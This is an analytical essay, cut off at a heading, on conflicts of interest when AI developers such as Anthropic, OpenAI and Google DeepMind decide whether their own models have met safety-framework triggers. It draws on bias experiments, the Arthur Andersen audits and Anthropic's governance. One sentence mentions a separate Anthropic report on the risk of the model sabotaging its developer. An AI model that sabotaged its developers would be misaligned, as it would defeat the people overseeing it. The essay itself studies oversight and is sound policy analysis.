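# Conflicts of interest when AI developers judge their own models against safety triggers

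## What a safety trigger is and who decides whether it has fired

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, called safety frameworks, that list the dangers they test for and the steps they will take if a model proves dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The central element of a safety framework is the safety trigger, a condition that requires more safeguards, a delayed release or a halt once a model meets it. A halt can apply to all or part of training, use inside the company or public release, and it lasts until the developer has met some requirement. The developer that wrote the trigger usually also decides whether its model has met it.

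METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. In that version, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks, of which nine contain conditions for stopping a release and eight contain conditions for stopping development.

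Most triggers describe an ability in words. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards before releasing the model. At the higher "Critical" level, it also needs them during development. A few triggers set a numerical limit. xAI, which develops the Grok models, wrote in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

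### From the first test to the halt

A determination is the formal decision that a model has or has not met a trigger. A decision that it has not is called a rule-out, and work then continues without the safeguards the trigger would require. Anthropic has documented its procedure in the most detail, so its trigger for automated research is a good example.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, gives two ways to meet that trigger. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research. Doubling the pace means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold,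 and at double the pace the yearly gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The developer first has to decide which models need testing. Google promises a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a Google spokesperson at first defended the release by citing the older model's evaluations, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks such promises, and suspects that the release was already running on a new model.

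Anthropic originally specified the tests for its safety triggers in advance. In October 2024 it dropped that rule and asked its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the trigger. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), fixed tests may miss new risks or prove too strict, and the best tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These reasons are sound, but the change also lets the people who will read the results pick the tests after they have seen the model.

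Even when a trigger is a fixed number, the developer can still dispute which models it covers. One week after xAI published its limit on lying, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. According to Gallagher, xAI responded that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding.

Evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability, because a model can fail a test that it could have passed with better instructions or more attempts. They let it reason in writing before it answers, or take the best of several tries. Extra attempts can make a large difference. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 percent of the time. An outsider cannot tell from a low score whether the model was weak or the testers stopped early.

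Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its framework and listed evaluations that lacked these two techniques. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low and began tracking the gaps. It also admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and explained that the delay gave its teams time to test better. There is no clear point at which a tester has tried hard enough, and each extra week of testing delays the product.

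Judging whether the automated-research trigger has fired requires an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic's earlier trigger in this area, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, was already hard to judge. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet it, but conceded that ruling it out with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

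Whether a safety trigger has fired depends heavily on whether doubt counts for or against the model. In August 2026, OpenAI reviewed test results and expert opinions on Astra, a model it had not yet released, and concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI counted that doubt against the model. If a developer has to act only when the danger is shown to be present, the same evidence lets work continue.

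**Deciding whether the trigger has been met**

At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the framework. These two make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination" on the quality of the assessment and on any plans to develop or release the model.

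If the trigger is met, the developer must decide whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic used to list the controls that each level required, but found such lists too rigid for future models and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. In most cases, its own executives judge that argument. Anthropic also recommends the most demanding safeguards for the whole industry, but does not promise to adopt them if other developers do not.

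**Ordering or declining a halt.** A developer does not always have to stop when a trigger fires. Anthropic commits to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the automated-research trigger, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay ends once Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with comparable models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic also promises to match their protections, and to delay until it can. In other circumstances it "would strongly consider" a pause. Meta commits more firmly to stopping development if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the twelve frameworks qualify what they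 say about pausing with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

### Who has the last word

Several of these frameworks changed during 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to show how it meets legal requirements, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, but no replacement is known. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's policy.

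| Developer | Latest known framework | Who makes the final decision | Can an outsider block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer; in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve | No. Outside reviewers can only comment |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025, under revision | Management, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | No outside veto known |
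| Google DeepMind | Third version, September 2025; announcement updated April 2026 | Internal councils under the February 2025 version; not confirmed for the third | No outside veto known |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as of December 2025 | Not confirmed | No outside veto known |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as of December 2025 | Not confirmed | No outside veto known |

"Not confirmed" means that the question is open, and the company may well have someone in charge. The OpenAI entry combines two accounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes how the advisory group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds the board committee and states that the advisory group "may" review determinations.

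Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Across the industry, they too found it unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The study graded written promises in texts that some companies have since replaced, so it is weak evidence of how companies behave, but better evidence that an outsider could not predict their behavior from those texts.

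Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to an independent check with real power. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The trust and the board must approve a Risk Report when the decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little marginal risk because rivals' models already pose the same danger. In other cases, the two executives decide and inform both bodies afterwards.

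The trust can also ask for an external review, an assessment by outsiders who have no power over the decision. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete version of the report and have 30 days to publish their comments. They can receive the report up to a week after the board does, so their comments may appear weeks after the decision, though Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished earlier. If the trust doesn't request a review, Anthropic must get one only if it has concluded that a model meets the automated-research trigger and has also cut important information from the public report. So if Anthropic concludes that a model doesn't meet that trigger, it has no duty to let outsiders check that conclusion unless the trust asks.

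### Conflict of interest and bad faith

A person or body has a conflict of interest when it gains or loses depending on the judgment it makes, whether or not the judgment is distorted. A referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams has a conflict of interest even if every call is correct. This differs from bad faith, in which the judge knows the right answer and gives another.

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first framework, as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure. Both statements can be true, but the first deserves more weight, because an insider has little to gain by admitting to the pressure and an obvious reason to vouch for the calls.

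Honesty alone does not settle the matter, as an example with invented figures shows. In this example, a halt would remove the danger completely at a cost of $1 billion, paid only by the developer. A disaster would cost $100 billion, of which the developer would bear $10 billion in damages and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. The chance of disaster if work goes on is *p*.

- The developer gains by halting only if *p* × $10 billion is more than $1 billion, so only if *p* is above 10 percent.
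- Society as a whole, the developer included, gains if *p* × $100 billion is more than $1 billion, so if *p* is above 1 percent.

Now suppose the chance is 5 percent, and everyone at the company knows this and says so publicly. Continuing has an expected cost to the developer of $0.5 billion, half the cost of halting, so the developer is financially better off continuing. The expected cost to everyone else is $4.5 billion. This conflict arises without anyone lying or misreading a test, and it exists at any chance between 1 and 10 percent. That range widens as the developer's share of the harm shrinks, and a developer that bore only a hundredth of the harm would never gain by halting, even if disaster were certain.

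In principle, a safety trigger can close this gap. A developer that promises in advance to halt at 1 percent has adopted society's threshold in place of its own. But the conflict of interest then affects the decision about whether the trigger has fired. At 5 percent, the company is still better off by $0.5 billion if it finds that its model has not met the trigger, and no instrument can measure the true figure. Competent and honest specialists might put the chance for the same model at 0.5, 3 or 8 percent, and the company can continue if its leaders find the lowest estimate the most persuasive. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of a conclusion one wants, and people often do it without noticing. Once a company has spent heavily on a model, escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course because one chose it, can have the same effect.

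Competition raises the probability of disaster at which a halt is worthwhile for society. If a rival would cause the same disaster half the time anyway, halting averts only half the harm, so the threshold rises from 1 percent to 2 percent. Anthropic defends its 2026 rewrite on similar grounds, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument is valid as far as it goes, but the developer also makes its own estimate of how much harm rivals would do regardless, and a high estimate favours continuing.

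### The case for letting developers judge

Developers know their models better than anyone else. They have the training records, the unreleased versions and the staff who can tell a real limit from a badly run test. They can also test a model during training, months before an outsider might hear of it. Gallagher, a critic of self-judgment, grants that there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead, since they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep up. She also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. These are strong reasons to have developers run the tests, but weaker reasons to give them the final decision, because a company can share its records and experts with someone else who decides.

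A disaster traced to a model that its developer had declared safe would also hurt the developer, by bringing lawsuits and driving away customers and staff. In the example above, a developer that expected to bear half of the harm would halt at 2 percent, close to the level at which society would want a halt. The penalties for breaking a framework are much smaller. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the cost of the halt in the example, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Liability is also limited because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and the worst disasters are the most likely to cause harm beyond that amount.

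Companies do sometimes rule against their own short-term interest. OpenAI's announcement about Astra was one such case, and in November 2026 the company listed halts it had ordered and a model it had held back. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief AI-written item that relays the Financial Times, says that Anthropic activated part of its framework shortly before its stock-market listing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has claimed that the company gave up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for its mission. The blogger thezvi quotes this claim in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. A list of sacrifices cannot settle that dispute, because it leaves out the halts that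 a disinterested judge would have ordered and the company did not.

Anthropic's own policy says that the best way to apply its recommendations across the industry is probably for third parties, rather than the developers themselves, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

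## Experiments on people who judge a matter in which they have a stake

Having an outsider judge whether a model has met a safety trigger makes most sense if a stake changes what honest people conclude from the same evidence. This is hard to test by observing companies, because people choose their sides. A lawyer may take a case because it looks strong, and an engineer may join a company because she already trusts its products. Psychologists and economists therefore assign people to sides at random and give everyone the same documents. If the two groups' conclusions then differ by more than chance would explain, the assigned sides must have caused the difference.

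The usual explanation is motivated reasoning. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) write that people with a stake examine unwelcome evidence more critically than other evidence. Staff at an AI developer might accept a low score on a danger test straight away but check a high score for errors. Even if each check were sound, they would correct only the errors that made the model look dangerous.

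### Litigants who read the same case file

Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. Pairs of participants negotiated over a real lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000 after an accident in Texas. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew that the other had too. They predicted how much a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement a neutral person would find fair. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they failed to settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

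Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file. Others read it and made their predictions first, then learned their side just before negotiating. The pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often. Earlier experiments had shown only that pairs with very different predictions tended not to settle, which could have been because combative people both predict and bargain aggressively. This experiment ruled out that explanation by changing only when people learned their side.

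The experimenters expected this result because they thought it was easier to interpret evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. If they were right, a developer gains some protection against bias by deciding what a test result will mean before anyone sees it. Anthropic gave up part of that protection when it stopped specifying its tests in advance.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case with 98 business students. Among 26 pairs who negotiated in the ordinary way, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants did, and nine pairs failed to settle. Across the whole experiment, this gap was a good predictor of whether a pair would settle, averaging $6,562 in pairs that did and $41,800 in pairs that did not.

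The 1995 result has held up only partly. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's side first again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. Their Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well competing hypotheses account for the data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They attribute this to the small size of the effect and count the replication as a success. That seems generous. The effect was in the same direction as in the original, but the new data give little reason to trust the size of the original effect, and the true effect on settlement could be close to zero.

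The bias in people's predictions seems more robust than its effect on bargaining. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned law students to roles in a mock Supreme Court hearing. After at most 40 minutes with the case, over half of the students arguing for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those arguing for the other side. The students playing justices fell in between. Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research also found lawyers and law students to be overconfident on average when they represent a client. Their own study, of 468 students from twelve American law schools, was the first to examine who is most susceptible.

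More information does not necessarily reduce self-serving bias. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that complex background information made negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome more self-serving. A long file gives each side more evidence to choose from, and the evidence on a frontier model fills hundreds of pages.

### Advisers who valued a company

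An important question for AI developers is whether people can set aside their own side's interests when they are asked for a neutral judgment and paid to get it right. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this with 112 people who answered advertisements in Pittsburgh. They worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. All of them read the same information about a company that was for sale.

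The advisers first reported to their clients. The experimenters then asked them for a private estimate of the company's value and told them to be as impartial as possible. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and an adviser who came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers put it at $9.8 million. Exaggerating in private could not help the client and might cost the adviser the bonus, so Moore and colleagues conclude that the advisers believed their own figures.

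Some advisers may simply have wanted to stay consistent with what they had already told their clients. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that working professionals have even more reason to be consistent. A developer that has told customers and investors its models are safe also has more reason to be consistent.

The advisers knew their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, but their average was above the professors' figure by more than three times that amount. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million too low. In a further experiment with another 112 people, 57 percent of advisers bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 percent of the estimates were that close. People's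 assurances that they have corrected for their own bias are therefore weak evidence that they have done so, even when sincere.

The experimenters also varied how they paid the advisers. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client's goodwill for up to $10 of further business. The method of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates. But with 56 advisers split between two sides and three methods of payment, each group had only nine or ten people, too few to infer that taking away executives' shares in their company would do little for their judgment. The results better support the conclusion that a flat salary does not make someone neutral, since the advisers on a flat fee still leaned towards their clients.

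Not meeting the client may reduce bias a little. Advisers who never met their clients favoured them by $1.39 million on average, compared with $3.52 million for those who had met them, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this motivated reasoning. Spamann prefers "role-induced bias", because *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) points out that the bias persists after people have given up the role and the motive that came with it. On that view, people build a coherent story from one side's perspective and then cannot easily undo it. Spamann adds that the cause makes little practical difference while a lawyer is working on a case. It matters more when designing a remedy, because if the bias outlasts the motive, a developer cannot produce a neutral judge by moving someone from the team that built a model to the team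 that reviews it.

### How auditors drift without deciding to cheat

The experiments above each concern a single decision, but a developer judges one model after another and has to reconcile each judgment with the last. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students chose which division of a company should receive research money. When the chosen division did badly, they gave it more new money than students who had not made the first choice did, an effect called escalation of commitment. Both groups could hope that the division would recover, so the extra money seems to come from responsibility for the original choice. Part of it could also come from greater faith in the division, since the students who chose it presumably thought it was the better one.

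In 2006, Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman used escalation to explain how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen could have approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. They describe a typical sequence over four years.

1. The auditor lets through an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow.
2. The client goes slightly past the edge. Objecting would cast doubt on the previous year's decision, so the auditor ignores it.
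3. The auditor approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping that the client will fix the problem before the next audit.
4. Auditor and client work together to hide what they have done.

The auditor ends up committing fraud without ever having considered whether to do so. At each stage, being honest means an immediate and certain loss of income and standing, and perhaps legal penalties, while going along only risks exposure later. People choosing between a sure loss and a possible larger one tend to gamble. Moore and colleagues call this process moral seduction, and think that most professionals subject to it do not notice the pressure building.

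They offer this as a hypothesis about Andersen and do not demonstrate it from the firm's records. Some of the misconduct was also plainly deliberate. Regulators found that Andersen had conspired with another client, Waste Management, to keep accurate data from the public. Several studies found that audits were worse when the auditor also earned large consulting fees from the client, but several others disputed that finding. Studies more consistently support the idea that audits get worse the longer an auditor works with a client, which is one reason to make companies change their audit firm on a fixed schedule.

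A series of AI models creates similar conditions. If a team decides that a borderline model does not meet a safety trigger, and its successor is slightly more capable, the team must either use the same reasoning again or explain why it no longer holds. Explaining why it no longer holds may suggest that the earlier model should not have been released. Each step can be small and defensible while the models move well past the point where the people who wrote the trigger would have stopped.

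Andersen had an internal check, the Professional Standards Group, which was supposed to hold the firm's auditors to the highest standards. The group made recommendations about the Enron account, but the firm's leaders overruled them. Moore and colleagues conclude that such groups need legal protection.

### Warnings, counterarguments and disclosure

The simplest remedy would be to tell people about the bias. Babcock and Loewenstein tried this with the motorcycle case, and it changed neither the predictions nor the rate of settlement. Participants who were told about the bias expected the other side to show it but thought they were immune.

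Babcock and colleagues had much more success when they asked people to write down the weaknesses in their own case. One of 23 pairs failed to settle after this exercise, compared with nine of 26 without it, and the average gap between the two sides' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676. Few remedies in this literature have worked as well, but the experiment was small. Participants also read in the instructions that judges often disappoint people in their position, so some may have adjusted their answers to please the experimenters. Spamann also tried a simple intervention with his law students, but the bias persisted.

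For a developer, the equivalent would be a written case that the model has met the trigger, prepared before the decision. Anthropic's practice of having colleagues criticise a draft Risk Report is somewhat similar. How useful this is probably depends on who reads the result. According to Moore and colleagues (2006), accountability encourages self-critical thinking when people respect their audience and cannot easily tell what it wants to hear. When the audience's preference is obvious, people look for reasons to satisfy it. Specialists who report to a chief executive with a product to launch can probably guess which answer the executive prefers.

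Disclosure is a popular remedy for conflicts of interest because it doesn't require removing them, but a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that it can make advice worse. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely, and some of those advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to reveal this incentive exaggerated more than those who kept it secret, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate once the listener has been warned. The result does not mean that disclosure always backfires. Cain argues in his doctoral dissertation that it has many shortcomings, but that some organisational settings reduce them.

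American regulators relied on disclosure to address auditors' conflicts of interest, with poor results. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to ban audit firms from selling certain other services, such as designing financial systems, to the companies they audited. Services other than auditing had brought the major firms 70 percent of their profits the year before. The firms lobbied against the ban, members of Congress pressured the commission, and it settled for a rule that let auditors keep offering consulting services as long as their clients disclosed the fees. The scandals at Enron and WorldCom followed. Two frauds do not prove that the rule had no effect, but the episode shows that regulators can end up requiring disclosure instead of adopting a reform that would have removed the conflict.

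AI developers publish a lot that is useful to outsiders about how they judge their models. But readers of a Risk Report have the same problem as the people estimating the coins. They know which way the author is likely to be biased but not by how much, and they cannot inspect the model themselves.

### From students to executives

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, playing for small sums in roles they had held for an hour. The evidence suggests that experienced professionals are biased too, although it would be reasonable to expect less bias from them. How strongly they are biased is less clear.

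The most direct test is another of the 2010 experiments. Moore and colleagues gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US firms five difficult accounting cases that the rules did not settle. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 percent of the time and the second group 21 percent. Neither age nor experience made a difference.

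Eight percentage points is a modest effect. If the auditors' employer made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about 4 percent of the time. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the auditors had good reason to be careful. They had recently joined from Arthur Andersen after its conviction for obstructing justice, their consent form had the words "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, and no client was really paying them.

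The experiment also tested whether it helps to form one's own view first. Some auditors valued the disputed item before they saw the company's figure, while others began by accepting or rejecting that figure. The order had no significant effect. This gives some reason to doubt that executives would judge a draft risk assessment more objectively if they first wrote down their own estimate.

Experience may even make the bias worse. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), the only participants who were too optimistic about a legal outcome were those playing roles in which they had long experience. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found self-serving ideas of fairness among people negotiating real contracts. Those negotiators were not randomly assigned to their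 sides, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be. A field experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat avoids that weakness.

Professionals also seem to show motivated bias when they judge conflict-of-interest rules for their own field. Carnegie Mellon University describes research that found this bias in physicians and financial planners. George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, had heard a hospital's staff object to such a policy and wondered whether their objections would seem ridiculous if they concerned another profession. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so a similar bias could affect how they define a trigger as well as how they decide whether a model has met it.

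None of these experiments reproduces the position of an executive who must decide whether to halt a product worth billions. The participants risked no lawsuits, prosecutions or career damage, all of which might encourage care. Moore and colleagues concede this, but doubt that such penalties cancel out the rewards of pleasing a client, because the rewards are immediate and the penalties are remote and uncertain. The experiments are good evidence that a stake can bias the judgment of honest and capable people, but poor evidence of how large the bias would be at an AI developer, where it could be larger or smaller than in the laboratory.

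### How small tilts add up

A bias too small to notice in any single judgment can still change the outcome. Suppose that a model does meet a safety trigger, and that the developer will declare the trigger met if at least three of five ambiguous judgments go against release. These might include whether the testers tried hard enough or whether a high score was a fluke. Staff who answered Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 had to make judgments about as uncertain as these.

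If each judgment goes against release with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that the developer declares the trigger met is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

With unbiased judges and *p* = 0.70, this comes to 84 percent, so the developer misses the danger 16 percent of the time. If a stake lowers *p* to 0.55, the figure falls to 59 percent and the developer misses the danger 41 percent of the time. An outsider who examined any one of the five judgments would see a decision that could reasonably have gone either way. A bias of eight points, the gap between the two groups of auditors, would lower *p* from 0.70 to 0.62 and raise the share of missed dangers from 16 to 28 percent.

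Real judgments are rarely independent. If the same team bases all five on the same data, they will tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, five judgments protect no better than one, and even unbiased judges would miss the danger 30 percent of the time.

A developer that knew the size of its bias could compensate by changing the rule. If two judgments against release were enough to stop it, judges with *p* = 0.55 would catch the dangerous model 87 percent of the time. This stricter rule would not necessarily stop more safe models. Suppose that unbiased judges would each judge against a safe model with probability 0.30, and that the same bias lowers this to 0.15. The biased judges would then stop a safe model 16 percent of the time under the stricter rule, as often as unbiased judges would under the original one. But the developer would have to estimate its own bias to choose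 the right rule, and the advisers in the valuation experiment were several times more biased than they estimated.

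## Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and the safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In its first safety framework, released in September 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a responsible scaling officer, and it has kept the post ever since. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on each risk assessment. Under the July 2026 policy, the officer also reviews major contracts, makes sure that safety work has enough resources, handles staff reports of possible breaches, proposes changes to the policy and interprets any unclear wording in it.

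These are wide powers for one person. An officer who thinks a trigger fits a new model badly can reinterpret it, or help rewrite it, and then apply it to that model. The officer could presumably also block a model by refusing to approve it, but the policy has no procedure for a disagreement with the chief executive. It also has no rule on who appoints the officer, how long the appointment lasts or who can end it. The officer must be a member of staff, and the policy does not bar the officer from holding another job at the company or owning its shares.

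In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would replace Sam McCandlish, its chief technology officer, as responsible scaling officer. Kaplan is the latest known holder of the post. Both men are among the company's seven co-founders, and both held senior technical jobs there while they judged its models. Boeing employees who certified their employer's aircraft were in a similar position, though they acted on behalf of a government agency.

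Both also own a great deal of the company. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, in September 2026 Kaplan held about 242 million shares and McCandlish about 243 million, including some stock options. After the company went public in November, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put each co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion. If a delay lowered the share price by 5 percent, someone with a $20 billion stake would lose $1 billion on paper. The company's leaders have pledged to give 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to an AI-generated summary above a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Someone who gave away 80 percent of a $20 billion stake would still have $4 billion, and people can also want money for causes they care about.

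Giving the job to a founder has some advantage. The leaders of Arthur Andersen overruled their own standards group, and a chief executive could overrule or replace an ordinary compliance officer just as easily. It would be harder to do this to Kaplan, because he has one of the seven votes that decide how the founders use their controlling share in the company. That makes him independent of the chief executive, but he still has a financial interest in the share price.

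### The board, the trust and staff who object

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the board's seven directors. The founders effectively control the other three seats through Founder LLC, a company whose single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, chairs the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, she also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that task but exempts companies under a controlling owner, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. A separate safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

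The trust has more power over the company than over any particular model. It can remove the directors it elected, and a new majority could then replace the chief executive, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss him directly. Replacing directors is a slow way to contest an imminent release. The trust has also gained smaller powers since April 2026, when Anthropic became required to brief it regularly and get its approval for the choice of external reviewers. It cannot formally block changes to the safety framework, which the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose and the board approves after consulting the trust.

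The founders and shareholders can also dissolve the trust if all seven co-founders consent and a majority of the shareholders' votes are in favor. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute about delaying a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". Requiring unanimity protects the trust, since one founder who sided with it could prevent its dissolution. However, all seven have similar fortunes in the same shares, so they may well be on the same side in a dispute about an expensive delay.

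Staff who believe the company has broken its policy can report it, anonymously if they wish, to the responsible scaling officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter. In March 2026, Anthropic published an expanded version of these rules, which also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. If the company confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public.

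This channel works best for clear breaches of procedure, such as a skipped test. It is much less useful when the two executives follow the prescribed process but reach a mistaken rule-out, because their decision can still comply fully with the policy. Anthropic also commissions an outside check of its compliance about once a year, which likewise covers procedure rather than outcomes.

Colleagues can challenge a determination only if they know the evidence. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share the complete Risk Report with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to show the complete report to at least 200 of its roughly 5,300 employees and gives other staff a version with minimal cuts. The company explained that some information is too sensitive to circulate in a growing workforce. That concern is reasonable, but the change means fewer people can tell whether the most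 sensitive evidence supports the conclusion.

### Lapses in the first year

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its framework and disclosed four lapses. One round of tests was late, and some test techniques were missing. Staff had also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing a model's autonomy, although the policy arguably required an amendment first. Finally, the tests in one area did not establish the required "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin that allows for a sixfold increase in scale between the model under test and a dangerous one. Anthropic had no reliable way to measure that distance and used rough predictions instead.

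The company judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the three-day delay but harder to verify for the missing margin, because the margin was meant to protect against what the tests could not yet detect.

Anthropic dealt with most of the lapses by changing the rules. It lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Some of the old rules probably were bad. The company said the three-month schedule made teams spend their time running evaluations rather than improving them. But a developer that can rewrite any rule it has trouble following will seldom be in breach for long. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, since few outsiders could have discovered them.

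### Claude Opus 4

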